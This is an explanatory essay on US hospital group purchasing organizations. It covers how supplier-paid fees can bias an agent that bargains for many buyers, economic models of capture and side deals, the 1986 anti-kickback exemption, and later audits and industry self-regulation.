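# Group purchasing organizations and the capture of agents that bargain for many people

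## What an agent that bargains for many people does, and what capture means

A group purchasing organization (GPO) negotiates supply contracts that its members, mostly hospitals, can buy under. The GPO trade association estimates that at least 96 percent of US hospitals use one. For example, Premier Purchasing Partners, a unit of the large GPO Premier, announced agreements for safety needles and syringes with four manufacturers, including Becton Dickinson, long the dominant American syringe maker, and Retractable Technologies, a small firm in Texas. A member hospital could order from any of the four on the terms Premier had negotiated. The manufacturer then pays the GPO an administrative fee, usually a percentage of what the hospital spent. The nurses who use the syringes have little say in choosing them. According to Retractable Technologies' *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), GPO and purchasing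 representatives make the vast majority of decisions about medical supplies.

*Group Purchasing Organizations* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, describes how group purchasing organizations (GPOs) are funded. The five largest GPOs told GAO that the vendor fee they received most often was 3 percent of the purchase price, that such fees made up about 92 percent of their revenue, and that they passed nearly 70 percent of the fees on to members or owners. At those rates, when a hospital buys $100,000 worth of syringes, the syringe maker pays the GPO $3,000. The GPO passes about $2,100 of that to the hospital and keeps about $900 for running costs, extra services or its own ventures. The GPO therefore bargains for the hospital but gets most of its revenue from suppliers, and it earns more when the hospital spends more.

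A GPO is one kind of aggregating agent, which is an organization or system that bargains with the other side of a market on behalf of many people or firms. Buying cooperatives and unions are older kinds, and an AI agent that shops or negotiates for large numbers of users would be a new one. Some of these organizations came to serve the parties they bargained with, or their own managers.

### Three families of agent

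American hospitals began pooling their purchases early in the twentieth century, city by city. Regional groups spread between 1960 and 1990, and mergers in the 1990s left a handful of national GPOs (Burns and Briggs, 2020, *Hospital purchasing alliances*). Hospitals own some GPOs but have no stake in others. Members funded the early groups, but supplier fees became the main source of income after Congress legalized them in the 1980s. A GPO normally negotiates terms without buying or selling anything itself, and its members remain free to buy elsewhere. In Burns and Briggs's 2014 survey of hospital purchasing managers, about 30 percent of supply spending did not go through any GPO.

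A buying cooperative belongs to the people or firms that buy through it, such as independent grocers, hardware shops or farmers. It often takes ownership of the goods, buying in bulk and reselling to members. At the end of the year it can return the surplus to members in proportion to what each bought, which is called a patronage dividend. Because the customers are also the owners, any overcharge should, in principle, be returned to them.

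Unlike the other two, which buy, unions sell their members' labor to an employer, and the price they negotiate is the wage. American law gives a union an unusually strong position. Moorhouse's *Compulsory Unionism and the Free-Rider Doctrine* explains that under section 9(a) of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union that wins a majority in a workplace unit must extend the benefits of representation to every employee in it. A worker who voted against the union gets the same contract as everyone else and cannot choose a different bargainer without persuading a majority or changing jobs.

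### Where the members' gain comes from

Part of the gain comes from volume. A supplier's cost per unit may fall as orders grow, and some suppliers will cut their price to reach more customers, according to the trade publication RevCycleIntelligence's account of a study of group purchasing. Suppliers also compete harder for a contract that covers hundreds of hospitals, and an agent that can promise one supplier all of its members' business may get a still lower price.

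Another part is the paperwork of establishing what the wards need, writing a request for bids and evaluating the products for every contract. Hu, Schwarz and Uhan (2011), in *The Impact of Group Purchasing Organizations on Healthcare-Product Supply Chains*, cite an estimate that this work costs a hospital $3,116 per contract when it deals directly with a manufacturer and $1,749 through a GPO. The $1,367 difference comes from case studies by Novation, itself a GPO, and nobody can confirm it independently, but Hu and colleagues add that even the GPOs' critics accept that there is a saving. The trade association HSCA makes a larger claim in *Hospital Survey Finds GPOs Save Money* (2010), quoting a hospital executive's guess that most hospital systems would need a six-to-one increase in staff to contract for themselves.

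A GPO can also afford product specialists and market data that a single hospital cannot, and it sees what many buyers pay. In a magazine's survey article quoted by HSCA, Gerry DeSilva of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles described looking up what peer hospitals pay and showing the figure to the hospital's own suppliers.

The purchasing managers in Burns and Briggs's survey broadly agreed that all this saves money. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave 4.14 to savings from lower prices and 4.06 to savings from standard contracts. The rating for savings from centralized staffing rose from 2.74 in 2004 to 3.60 in 2014. These ratings show where members think the benefit lies, but they are opinions from hospitals on the GPOs' own membership rolls, and a hospital association paid for the research.

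The saving on paperwork has a further consequence, which a little algebra brings out. Let *q* be the number of syringes a hospital needs over the life of a contract, *p* the unit price it could get alone and *g* the unit price through the GPO. Leaving membership fees aside, the GPO is the cheaper route as long as

1,749 + *gq* < 3,116 + *pq*, or (*g* − *p*)*q* < 1,367.

Washington Monthly's *Dirty Medicine* (2010), a critical account of the industry, puts a conventional syringe at about ten cents, so a hospital that needs 100,000 of them spends $10,000. The GPO's price could be 13 percent higher than the price that hospital would get alone, and the hospital would still save by staying. For a hospital that needs a million, the GPO's price could be only a little over 1 percent higher. An agent that delivers a real benefit can therefore bargain badly to some extent before any member leaves,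 and it can do so most with its smallest members.

### The principal-agent problem

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people, the principals, engage someone else, the agent, to act for them and give the agent some power to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what is best for the principals. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and Jensen and Meckling named cooperatives and unions among the places where it occurs.

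They divided its cost into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. For the syringe hospital, monitoring is the time its staff spend comparing the GPO's prices with others. Bonding is what the GPO spends to guarantee its own good conduct, for instance on an outside auditor. Residual loss is the extra cent per syringe that the hospital still pays despite both. Because monitoring costs money, a sensible hospital limits it and accepts the remaining loss. Some residual loss is therefore normal and does not prove that the agent has changed sides.

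Capture is a stronger charge. The term comes from the study of regulators, and Carpenter and Moss tried to give it a testable meaning in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Their definition, reproduced in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, covers regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by that industry's intent and action. For aggregating agents, capture means a lasting bias in the agent's decisions towards the other side of the bargain or the agent's own managers, to the members' detriment. This definition still requires a persistent pattern but not intent on the industry's part, because an agent can become biased without any supplier doing anything to cause it.

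Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that the public interest is hard to define and suggests inferring it from the statutes legislators have passed. A purchasing group is easier to judge, by what its members pay, after any share-back, for goods of the quality they need.

### Three kinds of drift, and two things that resemble them

The syringe fee is the standard example of capture through payment from the other side. Several experts told GAO that a GPO whose income rises with prices has little incentive to push prices down. Others answered that GPOs compete for members, which gives them a reason to keep prices low. GAO found little data to decide between these views. The fee is legal and appears in the contract, so this kind of capture doesn't require anyone to be corrupt.

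**The agent's own growth.** An organization can serve itself even when the other side is not trying to influence it. In the year to June 2025, Premier, then a listed company, collected $556 million in net administrative fees, out of about $1.01 billion in net revenue, and paid its stockholders $77 million in dividends (Premier, 2025). Its fee income fell 11 percent that year. The company attributed the final quarter's decline mainly to the larger share of fees it was passing to members. In the following quarter, fee income held level because members bought more (Premier, 2025). Fees passed to hospitals do not go to stockholders, and higher purchasing volume makes up the difference, so managers have a reason to favor volume whether or not it benefits the hospitals. The same figures also show that members had enough bargaining power to win a larger share of the fees.

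**Private gain by the leaders.** An organization may bargain well while its leaders enrich themselves. According to Washington Monthly, congressional hearings that began in 2002 produced many revelations about self-dealing and conflicts of interest among GPO executives. Such behavior fits Jensen and Meckling's argument that managers always control some resources they can use for their own ends, because nobody can monitor them perfectly and for free.

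The kinds can overlap, as when an employer secretly pays a union official, but they need different remedies. A ban on supplier fees, for example, would not stop an executive from steering consulting work to a relative.

An agent may also make honest mistakes. Over many contracts, some of these will happen to favor the members, and an honest agent corrects the ones it finds, whereas a captured agent's decisions consistently favor the same side. A single decision is rarely enough to tell the two apart, as a case in Washington Monthly's article illustrates. In 2006 the GPO Broadlane turned down a small company's surgical towel that had a strip visible on X-rays, a safeguard against leaving a towel inside a patient. It chose ordinary towels from two established suppliers at a higher price. A Broadlane executive would not discuss the reasons but said that the company weighs a supplier's reliability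 and the cost of dealing with more suppliers. A former Broadlane director who had seen the selection pointed to the fee, which is a percentage of the price and so is smaller when the price is lower. Both explanations fit the decision, and choosing between them would require comparing fees and prices across many of Broadlane's awards. Carpenter and Moss complain that most people who allege capture of regulators never try to demonstrate it.

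Members also want different things, so an agent that bargains for all of them has to disappoint some. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Huffman* (1953), the auto workers' union had agreed with Ford to count military service before a worker joined the company towards seniority, which helps decide who is laid off first. Workers without that service ranked lower as a result and sued, but the US Supreme Court upheld the agreements. The benefit those workers lost went to other members, whereas under capture it goes outside the membership, to a supplier, an employer or the agent itself.

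### Why members watch too little

Members often don't catch capture even when it costs them money, and the economist Mancur Olson explained why. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, starts from the fact that a benefit won for a whole group reaches every member, including those who did nothing to win it. A member who acts bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, which is a tenth in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million.

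Suppose a GPO has 1,000 members, and a bad contract costs each of them $2,000 a year. An audit that would expose and end the contract costs $50,000. Together the members lose $2 million a year, so the audit would save them 40 times its cost in the first year. A hospital that paid for the audit alone would take 25 years to break even. If all the members split the cost, each would pay $50, but a hospital that refused to contribute would still save $2,000 a year if the others went ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this structure as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each member gains by not contributing but all are worse off when nobody contributes. As a result, the bad contract stays in force even if every member suspects it.

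Olson saw two solutions to this problem. The first is for the group to be small or to have a very large member. A hospital chain that loses more than $50,000 a year to the contract, 25 times the typical member's loss, would pay for the audit by itself, and the small hospitals would benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small." It suggests that contracts get better scrutiny in a group with a few big members than in one with many equal members, at least for the products the big members buy.

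The other way is what Olson called a selective incentive, a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. He noted that farm organizations in the United States sign up most of their members by deducting dues from the patronage dividends of the cooperatives tied to them. A GPO could likewise fund audits by holding back $50 from each member's share-back. But the GPO's managers would then hold the money and, unless the members insisted otherwise, pick the auditor.

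Where a member can leave its GPO, leaving takes less work than auditing. A hospital that gets a better quote from a rival GPO does not need to know why its own charges more. GPO representatives told GAO that hospitals can switch whenever they are unhappy with prices, though one hospital said that converting to another GPO costs a lot. In practice hospitals stay for years. The average membership in Burns and Briggs's survey had lasted about 11 years in 2014, up from 9 in 2004, and managers rated their overall satisfaction at 4.02 out of 5. Long memberships could mean that members are content or that they find switching too much trouble.

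### Four questions for every case

The syringe hospital's agent gets most of its money from manufacturers. In GAO's figures, members' own fees made up only 3.3 percent of the large GPOs' revenue.

Federal rules require a GPO that relies on the legal exemption for supplier fees to tell each member in writing, at least once a year, what it received from each supplier on that member's purchases. The government may ask for the same figures, but GAO found in 2012 that the responsible inspectors did not routinely request them.

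Who can leave, and at what cost? The hospital can, with some expense and disruption. A unionized worker usually has to change jobs.

Who can dismiss the agent's leaders depends on who owns it or votes in its elections. In the 2014 survey, 38 percent of hospitals held shares in their national GPO. The others could complain or take their business elsewhere.

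## How a fee paid by the supplier changes what the agent bargains for

Suppose the members of a purchasing group need 1 million boxes of gloves a year, and a supplier offers them at $10 a box and pays the agent 3 percent of sales. The members pay $10 million and the agent earns $300,000. If the agent negotiates the price down to $9, the members save $1 million and the fee falls to $270,000. The agent loses $30,000, or three cents for every dollar its members save.

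So the percentage fee gives the agent only a weak incentive to keep prices high. Keeping the higher price would protect $30,000 in fees but risk annoying every member. If the lower price brings in only 11 percent more volume, some of it from purchases that members now make outside the contract, the fee returns to $300,000.

### When suppliers bid with the fee

The incentive gets stronger when suppliers can choose the fee as well as the price. Suppose one supplier offers gloves at $9 with a 2 percent fee, and another offers gloves of the same quality at $10 with a 3 percent fee. The agent passes 70 percent of its fees back to members.

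| | $9 with a 2% fee | $10 with a 3% fee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members pay | $9,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Agent receives | $180,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| Share-back to members | $126,000 | $210,000 | $84,000 |
| Agent keeps | $54,000 | $90,000 | $36,000 |
| Supplier keeps | $8,820,000 | $9,700,000 | $880,000 |

If the agent takes the $10 bid, the members pay $1,000,000 more and get $84,000 of it back. Most of their loss goes to the supplier, so a fee is a cheap way for it to win the contract. Any fee above 1.8 percent from the $10 supplier pays the agent more than the $9 bid does, so a 3 percent ceiling on fees would not have prevented this. If every bidder had to pay the same percentage, the agent would have only a weak incentive to prefer higher prices, and a fixed fee per box would remove that too.

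Sharing fees with members reduces the agent's temptation but doesn't reverse it. The five large GPOs that reported to GAO passed on between 37.6 and 100 percent of their fees in 2012, and an agent that passes on less than 100 percent still keeps more from the $10 bid. Defenders of the fees add that hospitals often own the GPO, as an article in Managed Healthcare Executive points out, so what the agent keeps is also theirs. But even if the agent returned every cent, the $10 bid would cost members an extra $1,000,000 and return only an extra $120,000 to them in fees.

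An agent can reasonably consider fees when it compares bids. One GPO told GAO that it looks at "total value", which includes quality, price, discounts, rebates and the fee revenue it expects. With a 70 percent share-back, the $10 gloves cost members $9.79 a box and the $9 gloves cost $8.87, so an agent that calculates honestly will still pick the cheaper bid by a wide margin. For the $10 bid to win, the agent would have to give a dollar of fees more weight than eight dollars of price, which members would notice at once if they could see the scoring.

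Even if buyers can't see it, they can still buy their gloves elsewhere. The agent would have earned $180,000 from the other bid, which is 60 percent of $300,000, so it earns less from this one only if the buyers of more than 40 percent of the gloves go elsewhere.

### Paying for savings, and the problem of side deals

Members could instead pay the agent 10 percent of whatever it saves them against a benchmark price of $10. A $9 contract would then earn the agent $100,000, and a $10 contract would earn it nothing. Under the supplier-paid fee, the same price cut would cost the agent $30,000.

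The weak point is the benchmark, which has long been a problem in drug-benefit contracts. If the agent can get the benchmark set at $12, a $10 contract pays the agent $200,000 even though the members have saved nothing. The arrangement also rewards an agent for buying cheaper gloves that tear. And a supplier that wants to keep its price at $10 can privately offer the agent more than $100,000, because it stands to gain $1,000,000.

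*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes how such private payments affect an organization with three levels. In its example, a worker makes parts, an engineer samples them for faults, and a firm relies on the engineer's report because it cannot judge the parts itself. If the firm can see all payments, a fixed salary is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. But when the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the engineer reports few faults and they split the reward. In the extreme case, where the firm sees only that the parts have arrived, no payment scheme gets useful information out of the engineer, and the firm is better off not hiring one.

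In Tirole's 1986 model, a supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. To prevent these deals, the supervisor's reward for reporting a fact must be at least as large as what the other party would pay to keep it quiet. In the glove example, the agent is the supervisor, and the fact is that the supplier would sell at $9. The supplier would pay up to $1,000,000 to hide that, so the members would have to offer the agent $1,000,000 to reveal it, which is all that they stood to save.

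In practice, the reward needed to keep the agent honest is usually smaller, because secret payments are inefficient. Tirole expected most of them to take some form other than money. If the supplier has to pay in consulting work and conference trips, a dollar it spends may be worth only 30 cents to the people who run the agent. A reward of $300,000 would then be enough, and the members would keep $700,000. Audits and gift bans can reduce the necessary reward even when they catch nobody, because they make favors harder to deliver. Tirole also argued that side deals are easier to sustain in long relationships, and that this is one reason organizations use outside consultants and rotate officials between posts. A GPO that negotiates with the same few manufacturers year after year lacks this safeguard.

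Members know about the administrative fee and can account for it when deciding what they themselves pay the agent, so it is not a side deal in this sense. The economic defense of fees starts from this point.

### The argument that fees leave members no worse off

Hu and colleagues, funded by Purdue University and not by the industry, give the most detailed version. Their model has one manufacturer, one GPO, several hospitals with fixed needs, and an outside source that sells the same product at a fixed price. The manufacturer and the GPO first agree on the fee. The manufacturer then announces its quantity discounts, the GPO sets the contract price that earns it the most, and each hospital buys wherever its total cost, including paperwork, is lowest.

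The solution starts with the hospitals' choice and works backwards. As with the syringes, a hospital will accept a higher unit price as long as the paperwork saving covers the extra cost. The GPO therefore charges the highest price that the largest hospital it wants to keep will accept. Suppose the outside price is $10, the largest hospital needs 10,000 boxes, and the paperwork saving is again $1,367. The saving is 13.67 cents a box, so the GPO charges $10.1367. The hospital spends $103,116 including paperwork, the same as it would have spent outside. A hospital that needs 5,000 boxes saves $683.50 compared with buying outside, because it has the same paperwork saving but pays the markup on half as many boxes.

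The fee is not part of any of these sums. If it rises from 3 to 6 percent, the manufacturer pays the GPO more, but neither hospital's total changes. Hu and colleagues proved this for two hospitals of different sizes and for any number of identical ones, and their computer runs on more varied groups suggested the same result.

The fee can't raise the largest hospital's costs, but only because the GPO already charges that hospital the most it will pay. In some cases the hospital would even do better without a GPO. When the outside source is expensive, a manufacturer selling directly may offer steep quantity discounts to attract small buyers, and the large hospital benefits most from those discounts.

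The model's results also depend on several assumptions. One is that hospitals buy the same amount when prices rise. If they bought less, a percentage fee would work like a sales tax on the manufacturer, which might then charge more. The model also assumes that every player knows everyone else's costs and prices, but a real hospital learns the outside price by asking for bids, which is the work it joined a GPO to avoid.

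The example also assumes that the outside price stays the same whatever the fee. Hu and colleagues report that manufacturers complain of having to raise all their prices to recover the fees, including prices to buyers outside the GPO. If a 3 percent fee pushed the outside price from $10 to $10.30, every hospital in the example would pay 30 cents more a box. Edelman and Wright (2015), in *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation*, showed how this can happen when a middleman stops sellers from charging more for sales that go through it. Buyers then pay nothing extra to use the middleman, so too many of them use it and retail prices rise. GPO contracts don't necessarily contain such a rule, but the result shows that an outside price can depend on the fee.

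Most of the dispute, though, concerns the bidding, the stage at which the $10 glove supplier beat the $9 one. Hu and colleagues leave this stage out of their model by assuming that the GPO has already chosen its manufacturer. The critics who spoke to GAO argued that fees distort the bidding itself.

The losing bidder could become the outside source, as a defender might argue, but it has no particular reason to offer a hospital buying 10,000 boxes the $9 price it bid for a million. If it asks that hospital for $10.50, the GPO's $10 looks like a bargain, and the hospital never finds out about the $9. If it did sell to any hospital at $9, every hospital that needs more than about 1,730 boxes would gain by going around the contract, even after the extra paperwork and the lost share-back, and the $10 contract would soon have no buyers.

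Hu and Schwarz (2011), in *Controversial Role of GPOs in Healthcare-Product Supply Chains*, modeled competition between two manufacturers. They used Hotelling's model, which places two rival products at the ends of a line and uses a buyer's position on it to represent how well each product suits that buyer. They found that a GPO increases competition between the manufacturers and lowers prices, but also reduces their incentive to improve existing products. In the model, ending the legal protection for fees would not change anyone's profits or costs. They also warned against reading too much into lower prices offered outside the GPO's contract, because the GPO's presence can itself push those prices down.

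In this model, however, the hospitals form the GPO themselves and it does not try to make a profit. A fee might do no harm there, because if a supplier adds 30 cents to its price to cover the fee and the GPO hands 30 cents back to the hospitals, everyone is where they started. The critics' argument depends on having both rival suppliers and a self-interested agent, but Hu and Schwarz's model lacks the self-interested agent and the later model lacks rival bids.

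Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, studied a middleman who recommends firms to consumers based on both the firms' prices and the commissions they pay. This raises both commissions and prices, and prices rise further as more firms compete, presumably because the extra rivals bid for the recommendation. Consumers gain from such a middleman only if searching for themselves would be difficult enough. A group purchasing organization (GPO) negotiates for its members as well as recommending suppliers, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is evidence against the idea that having more bidders is enough to protect members.

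### Why disclosure or a cap can backfire

Payments from suppliers can also do some good. In the model of Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, two firms sell rival products through an adviser who knows better than the customer which one fits. The firms set their commissions and then their prices, the adviser makes a recommendation, and the customer decides. A bad match costs the adviser something, whether through a fine, a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. Call that cost *w*, let *a* and *b* be the commissions on products A and B, and let *q* be the adviser's estimate of the probability that A is the better fit. The adviser recommends A whenever

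*q* ≥ 1/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2*w*.

Suppose the adviser receives $30 for A and $10 for B. If a bad match costs the adviser $100, the adviser recommends A whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being the right product, even if it is somewhat more likely to be the wrong one. If a bad match costs only $25, the threshold drops to 10% and nearly everyone gets A.

Some of this tilt can be useful. If the right product is worth $100 more to the customer than the wrong one, and A costs $20 less to make, then the best threshold for society is 0.4, where the expected loss from a worse fit equals the $20 saving. The firm with lower costs can afford a higher commission, so the adviser takes account of a cost difference that would otherwise not affect the advice. A $10 cap on commissions would move the threshold to 0.5. A customer with a *q* of 0.45 would then get B, which improves the expected fit by $10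 but costs $20 more to make.

When commissions are disclosed, a customer who sees that A pays the adviser more will trust a recommendation of A less and pay less for the product. Both firms respond by cutting their commissions, and the firm with lower costs cuts by more, so it loses sales to its less efficient rival. This is harmful when *w* is high, because an adviser with a lot to lose was already recommending A too rarely, but helpful when *w* is low, because the adviser was recommending A too often. If the two firms have the same costs, the commissions cancel out and neither policy changes the advice. Inderst and Ottaviani add that disclosure weakens the adviser's incentive to become well informed, because hidden commissions rise with the value of the advice.

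The model offers only limited support for GPO fees. Its measure of efficiency includes the firms' profits, and customers get no share of the gain from commissions because the firms set prices that take everything the advice is worth to them. In the model, a high commission is also a sign of low costs, but the $10 glove supplier could pay a high fee because it charged a high price. The model's customers learn about the commissions before buying, whereas a hospital receives the GPO's yearly statement after the gloves have arrived.

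The formula is more useful because it shows that the effect of a gap in fees depends on what the agent loses by choosing badly, which for a GPO can include members.

### When competition between agents disciplines fees

The 40 percent threshold for the glove contract applies if unhappy buyers give up only the gloves. Suppose the agent earns another $10 million in fees on everything else its members buy. If the hospitals that notice the bad contract leave altogether, losing less than 1.2 percent of its business would wipe out the agent's extra $120,000. Competition of this kind would strongly discourage bad contracts. One expert told GAO that hospitals often collect prices from every source they can and pick the best.

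For that to happen, members have to be able to compare prices after share-back and know about the offers their agent turned down. Home buyers are in a similar position with estate agents. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2018) covers 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered the buyer's agent a lower commission were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer, which the study attributes to agents avoiding them. Buyers were free to choose another agent, but they couldn't easily tell which homes their agent hadn't shown them.

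A rival agent also has to offer something better. If the $10 supplier pays 3 percent to every GPO in the country, a hospital that switches may find the same gloves at the same price. Agents may compete on share-back instead. With a 90 percent share-back, a hospital that buys 10,000 boxes at $10 gets back $2,700, compared with $2,100 at 70 percent. The hospital gains $600 but still pays $10,000 more than it would at $9. The larger share of fees that Premier's members have won likewise does not show that they are getting lower prices.

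Finally, leaving has to cost less than staying. With the share-back counted under both contracts, a rival's $9 contract would save this hospital $9,160 a year. If switching to the rival costs $50,000, the hospital would take about five and a half years to recover it from gloves alone, but Hu and colleagues note that GPOs typically rebid contracts every three to five years. The hospital would have to be overpaying on many products for a move to make sense. Dropping only the glove contract is much cheaper, but the agent can ignore that until the buyers of 40 percent of the gloves have done the same.

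## How American hospital purchasing groups came to be paid by suppliers

The Hospital Bureau of New York set up the first American group purchasing organization in 1910, and by the 1980s there were more than 100, according to trade association figures in GAO's 2014 report. Hospitals joined to save money, and they had more reason to save after 1984, when Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people, began paying them a fixed amount for each inpatient stay. A hospital could now keep what it saved on supplies such as syringes, but had to absorb the loss if it overpaid. In 2003 GAO told the Senate that persistent pressure to cut costs had made hospitals rely increasingly on purchasing groups over the previous two decades.

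The groups needed income, and suppliers had good reason to provide it because a single contract could give them access to hundreds of hospitals. However, federal law was an obstacle to such payments.

### Why supplier fees were illegal

The anti-kickback law, which dates from 1972, makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept anything of value in return for business that Medicare or another federal health program pays for. The ban covers payments for arranging a purchase as well as for making one. A violation is now a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, according to the American Medical Association's *Group Purchasing Organizations and Pharmacy Benefit Manager Safe Harbor* (2019).

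Courts have read the anti-kickback law broadly. The leading case is *United States v. Greber* (1985), described in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Fraud and Abuse OIG Anti-Kickback Provisions* (1989) by the inspector general's office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which enforces the law. A company that monitored patients' hearts passed 40 percent of its Medicare payments to the physicians who had referred the patients. The defendant argued that the money paid the physicians to explain the results. The appeals court held that the payment was illegal if even one of its purposes was to induce future referrals.

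A GPO's fee fails that test. The fee may cover real contracting work, but a syringe maker also pays it so that hospitals will buy its syringes. Without an exemption, both the syringe maker and the GPO risked prosecution.

### The exemption of 1986

Congress removed the risk in 1986 by exempting these fees from the anti-kickback law. According to the American Medical Association, a House committee thought that GPOs could lower costs for public and private payers by winning volume discounts. That is a reason for hospitals to buy together, but it would apply equally if they paid the GPO themselves. Having suppliers pay needs a separate justification. One argument, which GPO representatives and others made to GAO, is that hospitals could not afford the fees.

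Congress expressed concern about the size of the fees in a conference report from the same year and directed the health secretary to monitor them for possible abuses, according to HHS OIG's *Review of Revenue From Vendors at Three Additional Group Purchasing Organizations* (2005). In 1987 Congress told the department to write detailed regulations, which it issued in 1991.

The regulation, which the government publishes online in the eCFR, protects a supplier's payment to a GPO on two conditions:

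- The GPO must have a written agreement with each member. The agreement must either state that suppliers will pay the GPO 3 percent or less of the purchase price, or specify the amount that each supplier will pay, as a fixed sum or a fixed percentage of the members' purchases. If nobody knows the amount yet, the agreement must give a maximum.
- The GPO must tell each member that provides health care, in writing and at least once a year, how much it received from each supplier on that member's purchases. It must give the health secretary the same information on request.

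A GPO can take more than 3 percent from a supplier, even 10 percent, as long as the agreement specifies the fee. HHS OIG's draft would have required every agreement to specify every fee. Commenters objected that this was burdensome and that GPOs often could not know the amounts in advance. The office replied that Congress had worried mainly about fees above 3 percent, and it revised the draft so that GPOs would have to specify amounts only if a fee might exceed that level.

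The revision reduced paperwork but gave members less information. A hospital that signs an agreement for "3 percent or less" cannot tell at the time which suppliers will pay 3 percent and which will pay 1 percent. It learns the amounts later from the yearly statement, which does not have to include the bids the GPO turned down.

The same regulation is much stricter about referral services, such as a telephone line that helps patients find a doctor. Doctors may pay to be listed, but they must all pay on the same basis, and the payments may cover only the cost of running the service and may not vary with the business it generates. The service must also tell callers whether the doctor paid. HHS OIG explained that patients must receive this information before they make an important decision. A GPO's fee usually rises with every purchase, and members may not learn the amount until a year later.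 The rules differ because hospitals are professional buyers and because Congress wrote the GPO exemption itself, which left HHS OIG less room to tighten it.

The office did limit who counts as a GPO. A commenter asked about a nursing home chain that wanted laboratories to pay it "GPO fees" in return for its homes' business. HHS OIG answered that a chain of wholly owned homes is one buyer, so a "GPO fee" paid to its parent company would be a kickback. The regulation therefore excludes members wholly owned by the GPO or by a parent company that also wholly owns the GPO.

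The office has since been somewhat flexible about this. G2 Intelligence's *OIG Advisory Opinion Says GPO that Includes Labs Has Acceptably Low Anti-Kickback* describes a GPO whose owner, a health system, also owned about 1 percent of the members. The office saw little risk of fraud because those members got the same terms as the other members, nearly all of whom were unrelated to the owner.

### The scandal of 2002

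In 2002 the New York Times published a series of investigative articles on the industry and its two largest groups, Premier and Novation. One reported that Premier owned a stake in American Pharmaceutical Partners, a drugmaker whose products it had put under contract. A shareholding creates a different conflict from the one that the 1986 exemption allows, because it gives a GPO part of the supplier's profit on top of the fee, and a reason to deny contracts to that supplier's rivals.

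Members of Congress and others also asked whether GPOs were charging excessive fees, signing contracts with only one supplier, tying discounts to unrelated products and keeping new technology out of hospitals, as GAO recounted in 2010. Lynn Everard, a supply consultant who had sat on a GPO's drug contract committee, argued in Senate testimony that the exemption had given GPOs the power behind practices that were compromising competition (Everard, 2003). The Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee held its fourth hearing on GPOs in a few years to examine whether the industry's reforms were sufficient (*Hospital Group Purchasing*, 2006).

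Those reforms began with codes of conduct. By 2003, every GPO that GAO examined had written or revised one. All the codes addressed conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in suppliers or accepting gifts from them. Only some restricted single-supplier contracts or set a 3 percent limit on fees, which provided most of the industry's income.

The codes' effect is unclear. In 2010 the six largest GPOs told GAO that the codes and other initiatives had affected their contracting, fees and transparency. GAO also interviewed six hospitals and five suppliers. Some agreed that contracting had become more transparent, but most had nothing to report about whether innovative products were getting onto contracts. GAO warned that these answers could not be generalized to other hospitals and suppliers.

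### What the auditors found

The HHS inspector general's office sent auditors into three of the largest GPOs in October 2002 and later into three more. They compared the fees each group collected with its operating costs. The office published the results in *Review of Revenue From Vendors at Three Group Purchasing Organizations* (2005) and in a second review four months later.

| | First three GPOs, mostly 1998–2002 | Second three GPOs, 2001–2003 |
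|---|---|---|
| Fees from suppliers | $1.8 billion | $513 million |
| Operating costs | $487 million | $238 million |
| Kept for reserves and new business | $415 million | $58 million |
| Passed to members | $898 million | $217 million |

The first three groups needed 27 cents of every dollar in fees to cover their costs, or about 0.8 percent of the purchase price on a contract with a 3 percent fee. The second three needed 46 cents, or about 1.4 percent. The fees were well above the groups' costs, though in each audit more than two thirds of the surplus went back to members. The remaining $473 million went into reserves and venture capital for new lines of business. Those ventures may have been useful to hospitals, but the GPOs' managers could fund them without asking members for a contribution.

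All three groups in the first audit had at least one contract with a fee above 3 percent, and some suppliers paid as much as 10 percent. The auditors did not test whether the fees had raised prices.

The auditors did check whether hospitals reported their share of the money to Medicare. Medicare uses hospitals' cost reports to help set its payment rates, so hospitals should subtract any money they get back from a GPO from the costs they report. The 21 members in the first audit had received $255 million but subtracted only $200 million. Members of one GPO had subtracted 92 percent of what they received, and members of another only 54 percent. In the second audit, members had failed to subtract $5 million of the $123 million they received.

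When hospitals do not report share-backs, their supplies look more expensive than they were, which can raise what taxpayers pay. This also weakens the argument that a high price is harmless if the hospital gets part of it back, because Medicare does not benefit from a share-back that goes unreported. The agency that runs Medicare first said that its rules were already clear enough, then issued more specific instructions in December 2011. According to GAO, nobody at the Department of Health and Human Services had checked by 2014 whether hospitals were following the instructions. The department agreed to add the question to its audits.

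### An industry that supervises itself

Nine GPOs, including the five largest, founded the Healthcare Group Purchasing Industry Initiative (HGPII) in 2005, the year after one of the Senate hearings. The chief executives of the founding GPOs made up its governing committee. According to GAO's 2012 description, each member had to adopt a code of conduct, attend a yearly forum on good practice and answer more than 100 questions about its policies. An HGPII representative checked that the answers were complete, the other GPOs could comment on them, and HGPII then published an analysis.

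HGPII could expel a GPO that broke its rules but had never done so. In 2010 it added an advisory council of three people with experience in business ethics, but it had not yet defined the council's specific duties when GAO reported.

The same year, HGPII created a complaints procedure for suppliers. A supplier that had lost a contract and could not resolve its complaint with the GPO could ask for a review by someone from the American Arbitration Association. If the reviewer found that the supplier had lost the contract because the GPO had not followed its own process, the GPO was supposed to reopen the bidding, give the supplier a contract or ask its member council to reconsider. The decision did not bind the GPO, but HGPII could expel a GPO that ignored it.

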